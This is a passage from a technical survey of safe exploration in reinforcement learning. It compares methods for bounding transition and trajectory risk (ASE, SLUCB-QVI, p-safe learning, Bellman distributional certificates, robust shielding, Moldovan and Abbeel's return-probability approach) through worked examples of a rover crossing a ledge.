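ASE's own rule is much more conservative. It excludes an outcome only when the outcome has never occurred and the confidence interval for the action's whole distribution of next states is narrower than p_min. With 100 states, p_min = 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.001 for the interval, this takes about 1.5 million tries of the action. Applying the formula above to all the unseen outcomes at once, using Boole's inequality, would take about 1,150. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound on the amount of data.

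The assumption about p_min is harder to defend than the amount of data required. Every finite environment has a smallest nonzero transition probability, but the designer must know a number that is no larger. Suppose the designer chooses 0.01 and the true probability of a slip is 0.001. On a practice ledge at ground level, the learner then has a 74% chance of taking 299 steps without a slip. If it uses the simple formula, it would conclude from those steps that slips are impossible, and it would make this error far more often than the intended 5% of the time.

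#### Practising somewhere safe

The learner also needs a way to study a dangerous action without trying it. In ASE, the designer supplies analogies that specify which actions behave alike and how much their transition probabilities may differ. The tightrope walker can practise on a rope just above the ground and apply the results to the high one. The learner takes the interval from the practice rope and widens it by the permitted difference to get the interval for the high rope. The widened interval must still be narrower than p_min, because otherwise the learner could not rule out an outcome on the high rope that never occurs on the practice rope.

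The learner then adds new actions to its safe set if it can reach them, can return from them and cannot leave the enlarged set through any of their possible outcomes. With probability at least 1−δ, it never takes a harmful action, however long it runs. It also comes close to the best safe policy on all but a limited number of steps. The second guarantee requires that the safe set can grow wherever the best safe policy goes, so the designer's analogies must cover the return path from each of those places.

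ASE reached no unsafe states in a grid world of islands surrounded by danger or in a simple platform game. Roderick and colleagues also gave the analogies to three standard exploration algorithms, which reached between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states on average. ASE took far fewer suboptimal steps than safe versions of such algorithms because it checked only the actions its preferred route required.

### A safe action in every state

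A learner can stay safe without knowing where its actions might lead if it knows at least one safe action in every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) makes this assumption. The learner can then act safely in whatever state it reaches by chance, so it needs the transition probabilities only to earn reward.

SLUCB-QVI is designed for a setting where each action in each state has a fixed, unknown safety cost, which must not exceed a limit at any step. The cost is a linear function of known features of the state and action, and the learner receives noisy measurements of it. The algorithm keeps a confidence set for the function's coefficients and permits an action only if its cost is within the limit for every set of coefficients in the confidence set. The confidence event is that the confidence set contains the true coefficients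 at every step of every episode. If it holds, the learner never breaks the limit in any state. Each state has a known safe action that is always permitted, so the learner always has an action available.

This assumption holds when the learner can fall back on a default, such as a company's current strategy, but not for the ledge, because a rover on the canyon floor has no safe action. It therefore excludes exactly the environments where a random transition can do irreversible harm.

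The safe action must also be safe by a margin. The bound on lost reward grows roughly in proportion to H divided by the gap between the limit and the safe action's cost, so a safe action that barely meets the limit makes the bound much weaker. The learner needs intermediate actions too. Amani and colleagues give an example with two safe actions whose features have nothing in common. The learner learns nothing about the second action by repeating the known one, so it never tries the second, even though it earns more. They therefore require the available actions to include every mixture of the safe action's features with those of any other action.

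In a second version of the algorithm, the learner chooses its actions at random and limits only their expected cost at each step. This removes the need for intermediate options, but an individual action may exceed the limit. The first version had no violations in simulations of 10,000 three-step episodes. Amani and colleagues tuned the width of the confidence set in these simulations, so we can infer little from the result about the width their theorem prescribes.

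### Bounded disturbances and tasks of unknown length

Lew and colleagues study robots with continuous states, such as a free-flying spacecraft that has to move a payload of unknown mass. The next state depends on a known model, an unknown part with fixed parameters, and a random disturbance that stays within known bounds. The learner keeps a confidence set for the parameters. Before it acts, it computes a tube containing every state the robot could reach under any parameters in the set and any disturbances within the bounds.

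A simple example is a cart that moves according to

x_{t+1} = x_t + θu + ε_t,

where the command u is 0.1 metres, the unknown response θ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and each disturbance ε_t is at most 0.01 metres in either direction. After ten steps, the cart is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 metres from its start. If there is a wall at 1.15 metres, the learner rejects the plan. It can first make shorter trips to learn more about θ. Once it has narrowed θ to between 0.98 and 1.02, the tube ends between 0.88 and 1.12 metres, and the plan is acceptable. More data can remove the remaining uncertainty about θ, but not the 0.1 metres in each direction that comes from the disturbances.

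While exploring, the robot must end each trip in a region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. When it finds a plan whose whole tube is safe and ends at the goal, it carries out that plan. If the true parameters are in the confidence set at all times, the robot stays inside its tubes and succeeds with probability 1, so its overall success probability is at least 1−δ. If no safe route to the goal exists, the robot keeps exploring safely.

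This guarantee covers the whole task, even if its length is unknown. A learner that allowed some risk at each step would have to divide the total risk among the steps, and could not divide it equally without knowing how many there are. Lew and colleagues instead divide δ among the dimensions of the state. With six dimensions and δ = 0.06, each dimension gets 0.01, whether the task lasts ten steps or 10,000. This works because the parameters stay the same throughout the task, so one confidence event covers every step.

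Half of each share covers the possibility that noisy data mislead the learner, and the other half covers the possibility that the payload is unlike those in the training data. A neural network learns patterns of motion from earlier systems, and the theorem assumes that these patterns can reproduce the new system exactly. So δ partly refers to a random draw of the payload, as in the Bayesian reading of safe Bayesian optimization.

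The strategy is also conservative because it allows for every disturbance pushing the same way. If the cart's disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed, their sum over ten steps has a standard deviation of about 0.018 metres, but the tube allows for 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the standard deviation is about 0.18 metres and the tube allows for 10. A controller that corrects the cart's position along the way would make the tube much narrower.

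Each of the four methods removes transition risk by relying on different knowledge:

| Method | What the learner has to find out | What it must know in advance about transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, discrete version | Which states are safe | All the transition probabilities |
| ASE | Where actions can lead | A minimum nonzero probability, and which actions behave alike |
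| SLUCB-QVI | Which actions are safe, and the transition probabilities | That every state has a safe action, and which action it is |
| Lew and colleagues | Fixed parameters of the dynamics | Bounds on the disturbances |

### Should improbable outcomes count?

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, defend ruling out transition risk. They require the system to satisfy its constraint at every step forever, and argue that it can do so only if all possible next states are safe, "even those with low probabilities". Their model therefore lists the possible next states for each action without assigning probabilities to them. The main objection to this strategy is that it gives up useful actions to avoid accidents that will almost certainly never happen.

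The argument is sound for a system that runs indefinitely, because any fixed risk per step eventually leads to harm, as on the endless ledge. Roderick and colleagues reject per-step safety guarantees for the same reason.

The argument is weaker for a short mission. If a rover makes 100 moves with a risk of one in a billion each, the total risk is at most one in ten million. With δ = 0.05, the permitted probability that the learner's bounds are wrong is 500,000 times as large. Refusing these moves would barely make the mission safer and might prevent the rover from doing its job.

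Yang and colleagues also work with a deterministic environment, in which each action in a given state has exactly one result. An action's list of possible next states reflects the learner's ignorance, so trying the action once reduces the list to a single entry. The learner can then use a Lipschitz constant to shorten the lists for similar actions. If the constant is 2 and an action leads to position 1.0, an action at distance 0.1 from it must lead to a position between 0.8 and 1.2. The learner can cross off everything else, which may allow it to certify the second action without trying it.

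Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues prove that once a learner has certified everything its model allows, it can certify more only by ruling out outcomes for actions it has not yet certified. But all its data come from certified actions, so it needs a rule that connects them to uncertified ones. The analogies in ASE serve the same purpose. On classic control tasks, Yang and colleagues' algorithm expanded its certified region without any violations, and within a few iterations neither the region nor the model could improve further.

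Random transitions make such progress harder, because the learner can never rule out an outcome that sometimes happens. However much the rover practises, falling to the canyon floor remains a possible outcome of every step along the ledge. If the rover has to cross, α must therefore be positive, and the rover must learn how likely a slip is as well as whether one can happen.

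## How can a learner bound trajectory risk when the transition probabilities are unknown?

Suppose the rover slips with the same probability θ at every step along the ledge, but nobody knows θ. The ledge is 50 steps long, and the allowed risk α is 5% per crossing. The probability of n steps in a row without a slip is (1−θ)ⁿ. After n clean steps, the operators can therefore reject every θ for which this probability is below δ, which leaves

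θ ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0295 per step. Over a crossing of H steps it compounds to 1 − δ^(H/n), which is 78% for 50 steps. So after 100 clean steps, the operators still can't rule out that most crossings end in a fall. To bring the bound for a crossing down to α, the rover needs

n ≥ H ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1−α))

clean steps, which is 2,921 steps or about 58 crossings.

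If the true rate is 0.001, a crossing has a risk of 4.9% and meets the limit. But the rover would slip about three times in 2,921 steps, and it has only about a 5% chance of completing them without a slip. With three slips, it would need about 7,600 steps for the same certificate. The gap between the true risk and the limit, called the safety margin ρ, is only 0.0012. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5% and not just near it, the rover would typically need about 4 million steps and would slip more than 4,000 times. If the rover drives slowly, with a slip rate of 0.0002, the margin is 0.04 and it has a 56% chance of completing the 2,921 steps without a slip.

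The rover can't measure the ledge's risk from its own experience without taking that risk. A learner that must keep its risk within α from the start therefore needs another source of knowledge, such as a policy the designer already trusts, a simulator or records of earlier runs.

### How errors in the kernel add up

With many states, the learner has to estimate a whole kernel P̂, and small errors in it can add up to a large error in the violation probability. Let ε be the largest error that P̂ makes in the probability of any set of next states. The standard tool is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to analyse exploration. Its usual proof adds the errors of the individual steps, which for the violation probability gives

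|q_P(π) − q_P̂(π)| ≤ Hε.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts some errors twice. Once a trajectory has gone wrong because of an error in the kernel, it can't go wrong again for the same purpose. They instead track how much of the two state distributions still agrees. At each step, at least a fraction 1−ε of the agreement survives, so after H steps the distributions differ by at most

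1 − (1−ε)^H.

This also bounds the error in the violation probability if trajectories in the model never leave an unsafe state. Suppose the learner on the ledge has seen no slips and estimates θ as zero, when θ is really 0.0295. The old bound on the error is 148%, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100%. The new bound is 78%, which equals the true error.

The match arises because Lobel and Parr use what is in effect an endless ledge to prove that their bound is the best possible. Their agent stays in a good state forever in one environment and drops out of it with probability ε per step in the other. The correction also matters for average costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ε = 0.01, the old lemma allows an error of 99 in a total that can't exceed 100, and the new one allows 49.7.

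For small risks, however, the two bounds are nearly equal. With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, they give 5% and 4.9%. If ε is all the learner knows about its errors, it still needs an ε of about ρ/H to guarantee an error of at most ρ over the run. Estimation errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so the learner needs on the order of H²/ρ² samples of each action.

### Keeping every learning episode within the limit

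*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) bounds the trajectory risk of every policy the learner runs. The environment has finitely many states, including goal states and unsafe states. A policy is "p-safe" if the probability of reaching an unsafe state before a goal is at most p. This is the chance constraint q_P(π) ≤ α with p in place of α, except that trajectories end at a goal instead of after a fixed number of steps.

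#### The linear program

Let κ(x, a) be the probability that action a in state x leads straight to an unsafe state, and let ν(x, a) be the average number of times the policy takes that action before it first reaches an unsafe state or a goal. Then

q_P(π) = Σ ν(x, a) κ(x, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The formula is exact because the count stops at the first violation, so each unsafe run contributes once.

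The risk and the average cost of a run are now both linear functions of ν. ν must also satisfy a balance condition, since the rover leaves each state as often as it arrives there. If the kernel is known, a linear program can therefore find the ν with the lowest cost and risk at most α. In each state, the policy then chooses each action in proportion to its share of the visits to that state. The 2026 version allows the system to recover from an unsafe state and continue to the goal at further cost, so it uses a second set of counts for what happens after a violation.

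The paper's test problem shows how the program allocates the allowed risk. The agent starts in state 1, and its first action determines whether it probably goes to state 2 or state 3. In state 3, it can gamble for a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.1, but the gamble leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.8. With α = 0.5, the agent can gamble at most 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times per run on average. The best policy always gambles in state 3, takes the safe action in state 2, and chooses between its two first actions with probabilities 0.46 and 0.54, which makes the average number of visits to state 3 exactly 0.625. A policy that always made the same first choice would either exceed the limit or leave some of the allowed risk unused.

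#### Margins for an estimated kernel

If the learner simply puts its estimates into this program, the resulting policy may be unsafe, or the program may have no solution. The learner therefore gives each estimated transition probability P̂ a width

ε(x, a, y) = √( 4 P̂(1−P̂) L / N ) + 14 L / (3N).

N is the number of times the learner has tried action a in state x, y is the next state, and L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the number of states, actions and episodes and with 1/δ. The formula comes from an empirical Bernstein inequality, which accounts for the observed variance. With L = 15 and 10,000 tries, the width is 0.046 for an outcome that occurred half the time and 0.007 for one that never occurred.

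Let ε̂(x, a) be the sum of these widths over all next states. The learner replaces the safety constraint by

Σ ν(x, a) [ κ̂(x, a) + 3 ε̂(x, a) ] ≤ α,

where κ̂ is the estimate of κ. The factor of 3 comes from a proof in Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*. One ε̂ covers the error in κ̂. The other two cover the kernel, because the learner doesn't plan with P̂ itself. It chooses whichever kernel within the widths makes the cost lowest. That kernel may lie a full width to one side of P̂ and the true kernel a full width to the other, so they can differ by two widths.

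The proof then bounds the error at each step of a trajectory. If the plan assigns some probability to the wrong next state, the risk changes by at most that probability, since the risk from any state is at most 1. Weighting each error by the average number of visits and adding them up gives the term with 3ε̂. This is the additive argument of the simulation lemma, refined so that an action the policy seldom takes adds little to the total, even if the learner knows almost nothing about it.

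The learner is thus optimistic about cost and cautious about safety. It also subtracts a bonus from the cost of rarely tried actions, which makes it explore them when the safety constraint leaves room. If all the widths are valid, every policy that passes the tightened test is within the limit. The theorem is

Pr[ q_P(π_k) ≤ α for every episode k ≤ K ] ≥ 1 − 2δ,

which is the two-level guarantee with 2δ in place of δ. The user has to fix the number of episodes K in advance because the widths depend on it.

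#### The baseline policy

At first the widths are so large that no policy passes, so the learner runs a baseline policy, which the designer constructs from two pieces of prior knowledge. The first is an upper bound, T_max, on the number of steps in any run. The second is an action for every state next to an unsafe state that leads to an unsafe state with probability at most h, where h ≤ α/T_max. The 2024 paper required these actions to have no risk.

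The baseline takes the known action with probability u and otherwise picks another at random. Even if all the others lead straight to disaster, the risk per step is at most

uh + (1−u) = 1 − u(1−h).

By Boole's inequality, the risk over the whole run stays within α if the risk at each step is at most α/T_max. In the test problem, α is 0.5 and T_max is 5, so the limit is 0.1 per step. The known actions are treated as free of immediate risk, so u = 0.9 is enough.

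The ledge is a harder case because, with α = 5% and 50 steps, the designer must know an action that slips with probability at most 0.001 per step. Establishing that on the ledge would take about 3,000 steps without a slip, so assuming it supplies nearly all the knowledge the rover lacked at the outset. If the known action slips with probability exactly 0.001, u must be 1 and the baseline never tries anything else. If the known action is slow driving, which slips with probability 0.0002, the baseline can try another action on about one step in 1,250.

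A maximum run length, T_max, is a stronger assumption than the paper suggests. Mazumdar and colleagues derive it from the fact that every run ends eventually with probability 1, but this doesn't follow. A rover that has a one-half chance of moving forward at each attempt will finish eventually with probability 1, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees that it finishes. The designer has to know a limit or impose one, and ending a run early is safe only if the rover can stop safely wherever it is.

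The widths are also very conservative. Suppose the ledge is modelled as 50 separate spots, plus the canyon floor and the far side, with two actions, 100 million planned episodes and an overall confidence of 95%. Even if the rover never slipped, it would need about 20 million visits to each spot before a crossing passed the tightened test. The simple calculation at the start needed only 58 crossings because it treated all spots as alike and allowed only two outcomes per step. The algorithm learns about each spot separately and allows for 52 possible next states at each one.

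#### Tests of p-safe learning

The 2026 paper has two versions of the algorithm. In the plain version, a small change in the estimates can make the linear program's solution jump to a very different policy. The main version adds an entropy term, which rewards spreading visits over more actions and makes the policy change smoothly with the estimates. The same safety theorem applies to both versions because they use the same safety constraint.

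On the five-state problem, the version with entropy had steadier costs from episode to episode and a lower total cost. Telling the learner which states are next to danger lowered the cost further, because the baseline could then act freely everywhere else. Both versions kept the violation probability below the limit in every episode. This is only weak evidence for the theorem, because the plots average five runs, which can hide a single run above the limit, and because a limit of 50% is far looser than any real application would allow.

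The paper also states that entropy improves the bound on excess cost by removing a factor that becomes very large when the baseline's risk is close to α. But the weight on the entropy term contains the same factor, and the last step of the proof drops it. The proof as written therefore doesn't establish the improvement, though the safety theorem is unaffected.

### Certifying a policy before running it

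A different approach is to collect data first and run a policy only once its trajectory risk has a valid upper bound. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, do this for a broader type of violation. Each step of a run may have a cost, and the run is a violation if its total discounted cost exceeds a budget d. The chance constraint is

Pr[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) > d ] ≤ α,

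where c is the cost and γ is the discount factor. (The paper writes δ for the allowed risk and ζ for the probability of confidence failure.)

#### The remaining budget

The backward recursion for a known kernel needs only the present state, because a rover is either already in violation or not. With a budget, the risk also depends on how much of the budget has been used. Suppose a rover can survive two scrapes but not three, and each of its next ten steps causes a scrape with probability 0.1. From the same position, the probability of a violation is 7% if the rover has no scrapes so far and 65% if it already has two.

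Lu and Yi therefore add the remaining budget b to the state. If q(s, b, h) is the probability that the budget runs out, starting from state s at step h, then

q(s, b, h) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′, h+1),

where b′ is what remains after paying for action a. The policy may also use b, so a rover can drive more carefully after its second scrape.

To keep the table finite, the method measures the budget in small units and stops after a fixed number of steps. It sets aside enough of the budget to cover all costs after the last step. It also rounds the initial budget down and every cost up, so rounding can make a safe policy look unsafe but not the reverse.

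#### One confidence set for every policy

When the kernel is unknown, the learner draws n samples of the next state for every state and action, and builds a confidence set C(s, a) around the observed frequencies. It then replaces the average in the recursion by the worst case:

q̄(s, b, h) = max over p in C(s, a) of Σ_{s′} p(s′) · q̄(s′, b′, h+1).

The value at the start is the Bellman distributional certificate. If every confidence set contains the true probabilities, the certificate is at least as large as the true violation probability. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the value equals the true risk. At each earlier step, the maximum is taken over a set that includes the true probabilities, so the true risk can't exceed the value.

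This argument holds for all policies at once because the confidence sets describe the environment, not any particular policy. The learner can therefore look at the data, choose the policy with the best estimated return among those whose certificates pass, and still rely on the certificate. If it tested each policy separately, it would need new data for each or a correction for the number of policies, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. The learner also uses the same sets at every step and budget level, so a finer budget grid requires more computation but no more data.

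The confidence sets rely on relative entropy, a measure of how strongly data from one distribution would count against another:

D(P̂ ‖ p) = Σ P̂(s′) ln( P̂(s′) / p(s′) ).

C(s, a) contains every p with D(P̂ ‖ p) ≤ c_n, where

c_n = [ (k−1) ln(n+1) + ln(|S||A|/δ) ] / n.

Here k is a known limit on the number of possible next states, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. If the record contains no slips, D(P̂ ‖ p) is still finite for a p that includes them, so the set still allows for slips. With the order reversed, D(p ‖ P̂) would be infinite, and the learner would conclude that slips are impossible.

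On the ledge, n clean steps give D = ln(1/(1−θ)), so the largest slip rate in the set is 1 − e^(−c_n) and the certified risk bound for a crossing is 1 − e^(−H·c_n). A learner that knows all steps are alike and have two outcomes needs about 12,100 clean steps to certify a risk of at most 5%. The direct calculation requires 2,921, about a quarter as many, mainly because it doesn't have the ln(n+1) term.

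#### Why relative entropy helps

Relative entropy can distinguish errors that have the same ε. Suppose wind pushes the rover left or right at each of 100 steps. The learner estimates even odds, while the true odds are 51 to 49. The error per step is 0.01, and adding it up over the run gives a useless bound of 100%. The relative entropy D is 0.0002 per step, or 0.02 for the whole run. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most √(D/2), which is 10% for the whole run. The largest actual difference is about 8%.

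Suppose the learner estimates a slip rate of 0 and the true rate is 0.01. The error is again 0.01 per step, but the relative entropy is about 0.01, fifty times as high as for the wind. Over 100 steps, the true difference in risk is 63 percentage points. An unexpected fall is easier to notice than an error in the odds of a common event, which is partly hidden by the ordinary variation from run to run.

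The general argument has three steps. The probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The relative entropy between the two distributions over whole paths is therefore the sum of the relative entropies of the steps, averaged over the states the policy visits. Each of these is at most c_n, so

D(paths under P̂ ‖ paths under P) ≤ H c_n,

and by Pinsker's inequality

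|q_P̂(π) − q_P(π)| ≤ √( H c_n / 2 ).

Ignoring logarithms, c_n is some constant C divided by n. The error is then at most ρ once

n ≥ C H / (2ρ²).

If the learner instead applied Pinsker's inequality to each step and added the results, the bound would be H√(c_n/2), and it would need

n ≥ C H² / (2ρ²).

For a run of 50 steps, that is 50 times as many samples. The saving is largest when transitions vary a lot, as with the wind. Where every step is nearly certain, as on the ledge, Bernstein widths are narrow enough that adding them up can also give a sample requirement proportional to H.

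The worst kernel in the confidence sets is also within H c_n of the estimate, so the certificate exceeds the true risk by at most 2√(H c_n/2). Once the learner has enough data, a policy with a margin of ρ will therefore pass, even if the learner rejects every policy whose certificate is above α − ¾ρ.

#### How many samples are necessary

The full theorem also covers the return. Let H now stand for 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. Up to logarithms and a constant that depends on k, it suffices to draw

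H³/η² + H/ρ²

samples for each state and action. With probability at least 1−δ, the learner then returns a policy that satisfies the chance constraint, and whose return is within η of the best available policy with a margin of ρ, apart from any error made by the planner. The first term is the usual price of estimating returns, and the second is the price of certifying safety.

Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound, so no learner can do much better. In each of their example's many states, one unknown action lets the rover survive a step with probability 1 − 1/(4H), and every other action has a higher probability of failure, by an amount proportional to ρ/H. Always choosing the right action gives a risk of about 22% over H steps, and the allowed risk is only ρ higher, so the learner must identify the right action in nearly every state. Each sample shows only whether the rover survived one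 step, and the relative entropy between the outcomes of a right and a wrong action is at most about ρ²/H. Telling them apart therefore takes about H/ρ² samples per action.

The upper bound depends on a planner that can search the certified policies, and this search may be the harder part in practice. Even when the transitions are known and deterministic, finding the best deterministic policy under such a constraint is NP-hard. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which items have values and weights and the total weight must not exceed a limit. The theorem does not cover randomized policies, for which the paper has a second algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error and checks the result on fresh trajectories.

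#### A battery on a power grid

Lu and Yi tested the certificates on a simulated electricity network with 14 connection points and a battery at one of them. Each of the 176 states combines the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand. The battery has five rates of charging and discharging. The cost measures how far the most heavily loaded line is over its capacity. The probability that the total discounted overload exceeds 0.30 must be at most 15%.

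The learner chose among 145 simple policies. The comparison method used the same confidence sets but limited the expected overload to 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. By Markov's inequality, this limit implies the chance constraint. This method could also choose at random between policies at the start of each run. The team ran 60 trials at each sample size.

| Samples per state and action | With certificates | With the expected-cost limit |
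| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 or fewer | No policy in any trial | No policy in any trial |
| 1,500 | A policy in 59 of 60 trials, return 4.45213 | No policy in any trial |
| 4,000 | The best safe policy in 52 of 60 trials | No policy in any trial |
| 5,000 | The best safe policy in all 60 trials, return 4.46376 | No policy in any trial |
| 20,000 | A policy in all 60 trials | A policy in all 60 trials, average return 4.45271 |
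| Transitions known exactly | 4.46376 | 4.45525 |

More data removes the caution that comes from uncertainty about the kernel, but the last row shows that the expected-cost method would stay at 4.45525 even with perfect knowledge, because its constraint is stricter than necessary. The difference in return is only 0.2%, so the main benefit of the certificates on this network is that they need far fewer samples.

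The returns differed more in an artificial problem with eight decisions between a safe and a risky action. With 8 million samples per action, the certificates led to an average return of 4.400, close to the best possible 4.404, while the expected-cost method reached 3.908. A visit to the bad state can incur a cost of up to twice the budget. Markov's inequality is loose by about the same factor, so the expected-cost method had to reject many policies that met the chance constraint.

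All 599 policies that the certificates approved in the grid experiment satisfied the constraint, although δ was 0.05. The certificates worked with 5,000 samples per state and action, whereas the condition in the proof would require about 10 billion at the experiment's margin of 0.0035. The proof requires more data because it covers the worst environment and uses Pinsker's inequality, while the learner computes the certificate directly from the recursion.

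### Where the samples come from

Lu and Yi assume that the learner can sample any action in any state any number of times. The grid experiment used 5,000 samples of each of 880 state-action pairs, or 4.4 million transitions. Their guarantee covers the policy that the learner returns, not the sampling. On a real ledge, the rover would have to try every action at every spot thousands of times, including the actions that send it over the edge. Sampling in a simulator does no harm, but the confidence sets then describe the simulator's kernel, and the probability δ doesn't cover the possibility that real rock is more slippery than simulated rock.

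By contrast, the guarantee from Mazumdar and colleagues covers every episode of learning on the real system, where the learner can visit only the states that its policies reach. But the designer must supply low-risk actions before the first episode.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier shield based on safety levels, which needed the exact transition probabilities. The new shield uses data from earlier runs or a simulator to build a confidence set of transition probabilities for each action. It then requires the average safety level of the next states to stay within the current level for all transition probabilities in these sets.

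In the earlier example, the rover landed on gravel with probability 0.1, which left a level of 0.033 for firm ground. If the data show only that the probability of gravel is between 0.05 and 0.15, the shield must use 0.15. The level on gravel must be at least 0.2, so gravel then takes up 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 of the allowed 0.05, and the level on firm ground falls to 0.02/0.85, or about 0.024. If the probability of gravel could be above 0.25, the shield blocks the move.

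If the confidence sets are valid, the shield keeps the violation probability within α during both learning and later use. It also permits every policy that is safe under all the kernels in the sets, so it is no stricter than necessary given the data. In the paper's experiments, shields built from plain frequency estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement, while the new shields met it and allowed better returns as the data grew. But the initial data must be good enough. With only 100 clean steps recorded, the worst-case risk of crossing the ledge is 78%, so no shield can keep the risk within 5% for a rover that has to cross it.

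| Method | Policies that the guarantee covers | Source of the data | What the designer must supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazumdar and colleagues | Every policy run during learning | The learner's own episodes | A low-risk action in every state next to danger, and a limit on the length of a run |
| Lu and Yi | The policy returned at the end | Free sampling of every state and action | A limit on the number of outcomes per action, and a planner |
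| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Every policy run under the shield | Earlier runs or a simulator | Enough data to show that at least one policy is safe |

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the transition probabilities while the learner explores under the shield. The learner knows in advance which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and has to decide when to recompute the shield and how to balance exploration against safety. For the rover, this knowledge would be a map showing that each step leads either to the next spot or to the canyon floor. The map rules out the other 50 next states but does not show how often the rover slips, so certifying the crossing from clean steps alone would still take 2,921 of them.

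## Can the two probabilities be combined into one number?

Someone who has to decide whether to send the rover out tomorrow may want a single figure for the chance of losing it, not an α and a δ. That figure is the combined violation probability, the chance of harm averaged over both the unknown environment and the random trajectory:

q̄(π) = E[ q_P(π) ].

The average runs over every kernel P that might be the true one, weighted by its plausibility.

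### Converting between one number and two

A two-level guarantee limits the chance of harm in a single run. Either the learner's bounds are wrong, which has probability at most δ, or they are right and chance causes a violation, which has probability at most α. Therefore

Pr[violation in one run] ≤ δ + α.

The slightly tighter bound δ + (1−δ)α gives 5.95% for α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Most of this comes from δ. Dividing α by ten lowers the total to 5.1%, while dividing δ by ten lowers it to 1.5%.

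If δ is a frequentist probability, the sum applies before the learner collects its data. Afterwards, the bounds are either right or wrong, and saying how likely each is requires a prior over environments.

The reverse conversion loses much more. By Markov's inequality,

Pr[ q_P(π) ≥ α ] ≤ q̄(π) / α.

A combined probability of 1% therefore gives only 80% confidence that the true risk is at most 5%. The bound is tight, because the average risk is 1% if one environment in five has a risk of 5% and the others have none. For 95% confidence in the same limit, the combined probability would have to be 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05).

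Converting a two-level guarantee into one number and back can leave no guarantee. If α = δ = 0.05, the combined probability is at most 9.75%. Applying Markov's inequality to that figure alone gives a bound of 195% on the probability that the risk exceeds 5%.

### Averaging over beliefs and trajectories

Moldovan and Abbeel built the best-known exploration method that uses a combined number. Their learner has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible environments. It explores with one policy until a random recall time, then switches to a second policy to go home. The probability of getting home, averaged over the belief and over everything that can happen on the way out and back, must be at least a chosen level.

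The learner has to pick one return policy for all the environments it considers possible. Suppose a plateau has two ways down, and the rover knows that exactly one is passable but not which. A safe way home exists in every possible environment, but if a wrong choice is fatal, the rover's return probability is only 50%.

Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard in general. The shortcut of averaging the transition probabilities and planning as if the average were the true environment can make an unsafe policy appear safe. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely environments, in which repeating one action is unsafe under the belief but safe in the average model.

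For example, suppose a rover is at the bottom of a crater, and there is a 50% chance that the slope is shallow enough to climb. If it is, every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails, so the rover has a 50% chance of getting out however often it tries. In the average model, each attempt instead has an independent 50% chance of success, as if the slope were chosen again each time, so the rover has a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten attempts.

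#### A penalty for doubt

Moldovan and Abbeel still plan in the average model, but subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. The exact penalty would depend on how the transition probabilities vary together with the chance of getting home afterwards. In the crater, staying at the bottom is likely in exactly the environment where staying there is hopeless. The exact penalty is 0.25 per attempt, and the value v of repeated attempts then satisfies

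v = −0.25 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v,

which gives the correct answer of 0.5.

The exact penalty is hard to compute because it depends on the policy. Since the chance of getting home always lies between 0 and 1, the method assumes the worst combination and uses

Σ_{s′} E[ max(0, p(s′) − P(s′)) ],

where P(s′) is the uncertain probability of moving to state s′ and p(s′) is its average under the belief. The result is a lower bound on the return probability, and an ordinary planner can enforce it efficiently.

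For a slope that is passable with probability p, this penalty is 2p(1−p), and the bound on the return probability is 2p − 1. At p = 0.8, the learner assumes a return probability of only 0.6, so it overestimates the chance of failure by a factor of two. In the crater, where p = 0.5, the bound is zero.

#### Results on Mars terrain

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so craters were easy to enter and hard to leave. They measured the rover's learning as the reduction in the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map.

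| Required return probability | Reduction in entropy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

Without the requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it explored less than it did under even the strictest setting in the table. A requirement of 1.0 was impossible to meet, and a requirement of 0.98 in the average model did as badly as no requirement. This terrain has the same structure as the crater example, since a slope is either passable or not.

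These results show that the requirement helps exploration, but they do not test whether the rover gets home 98% of the time. They also involve little chance, because the heights determine the result of every move. The 0.98 expresses a belief about the map. The algorithm also replans after each step and treats the rover's current position as the new home. Each plan is allowed its own 2% risk of failing to return, so the requirement does not limit the risk over the whole mission to 2%.

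### The case for one number

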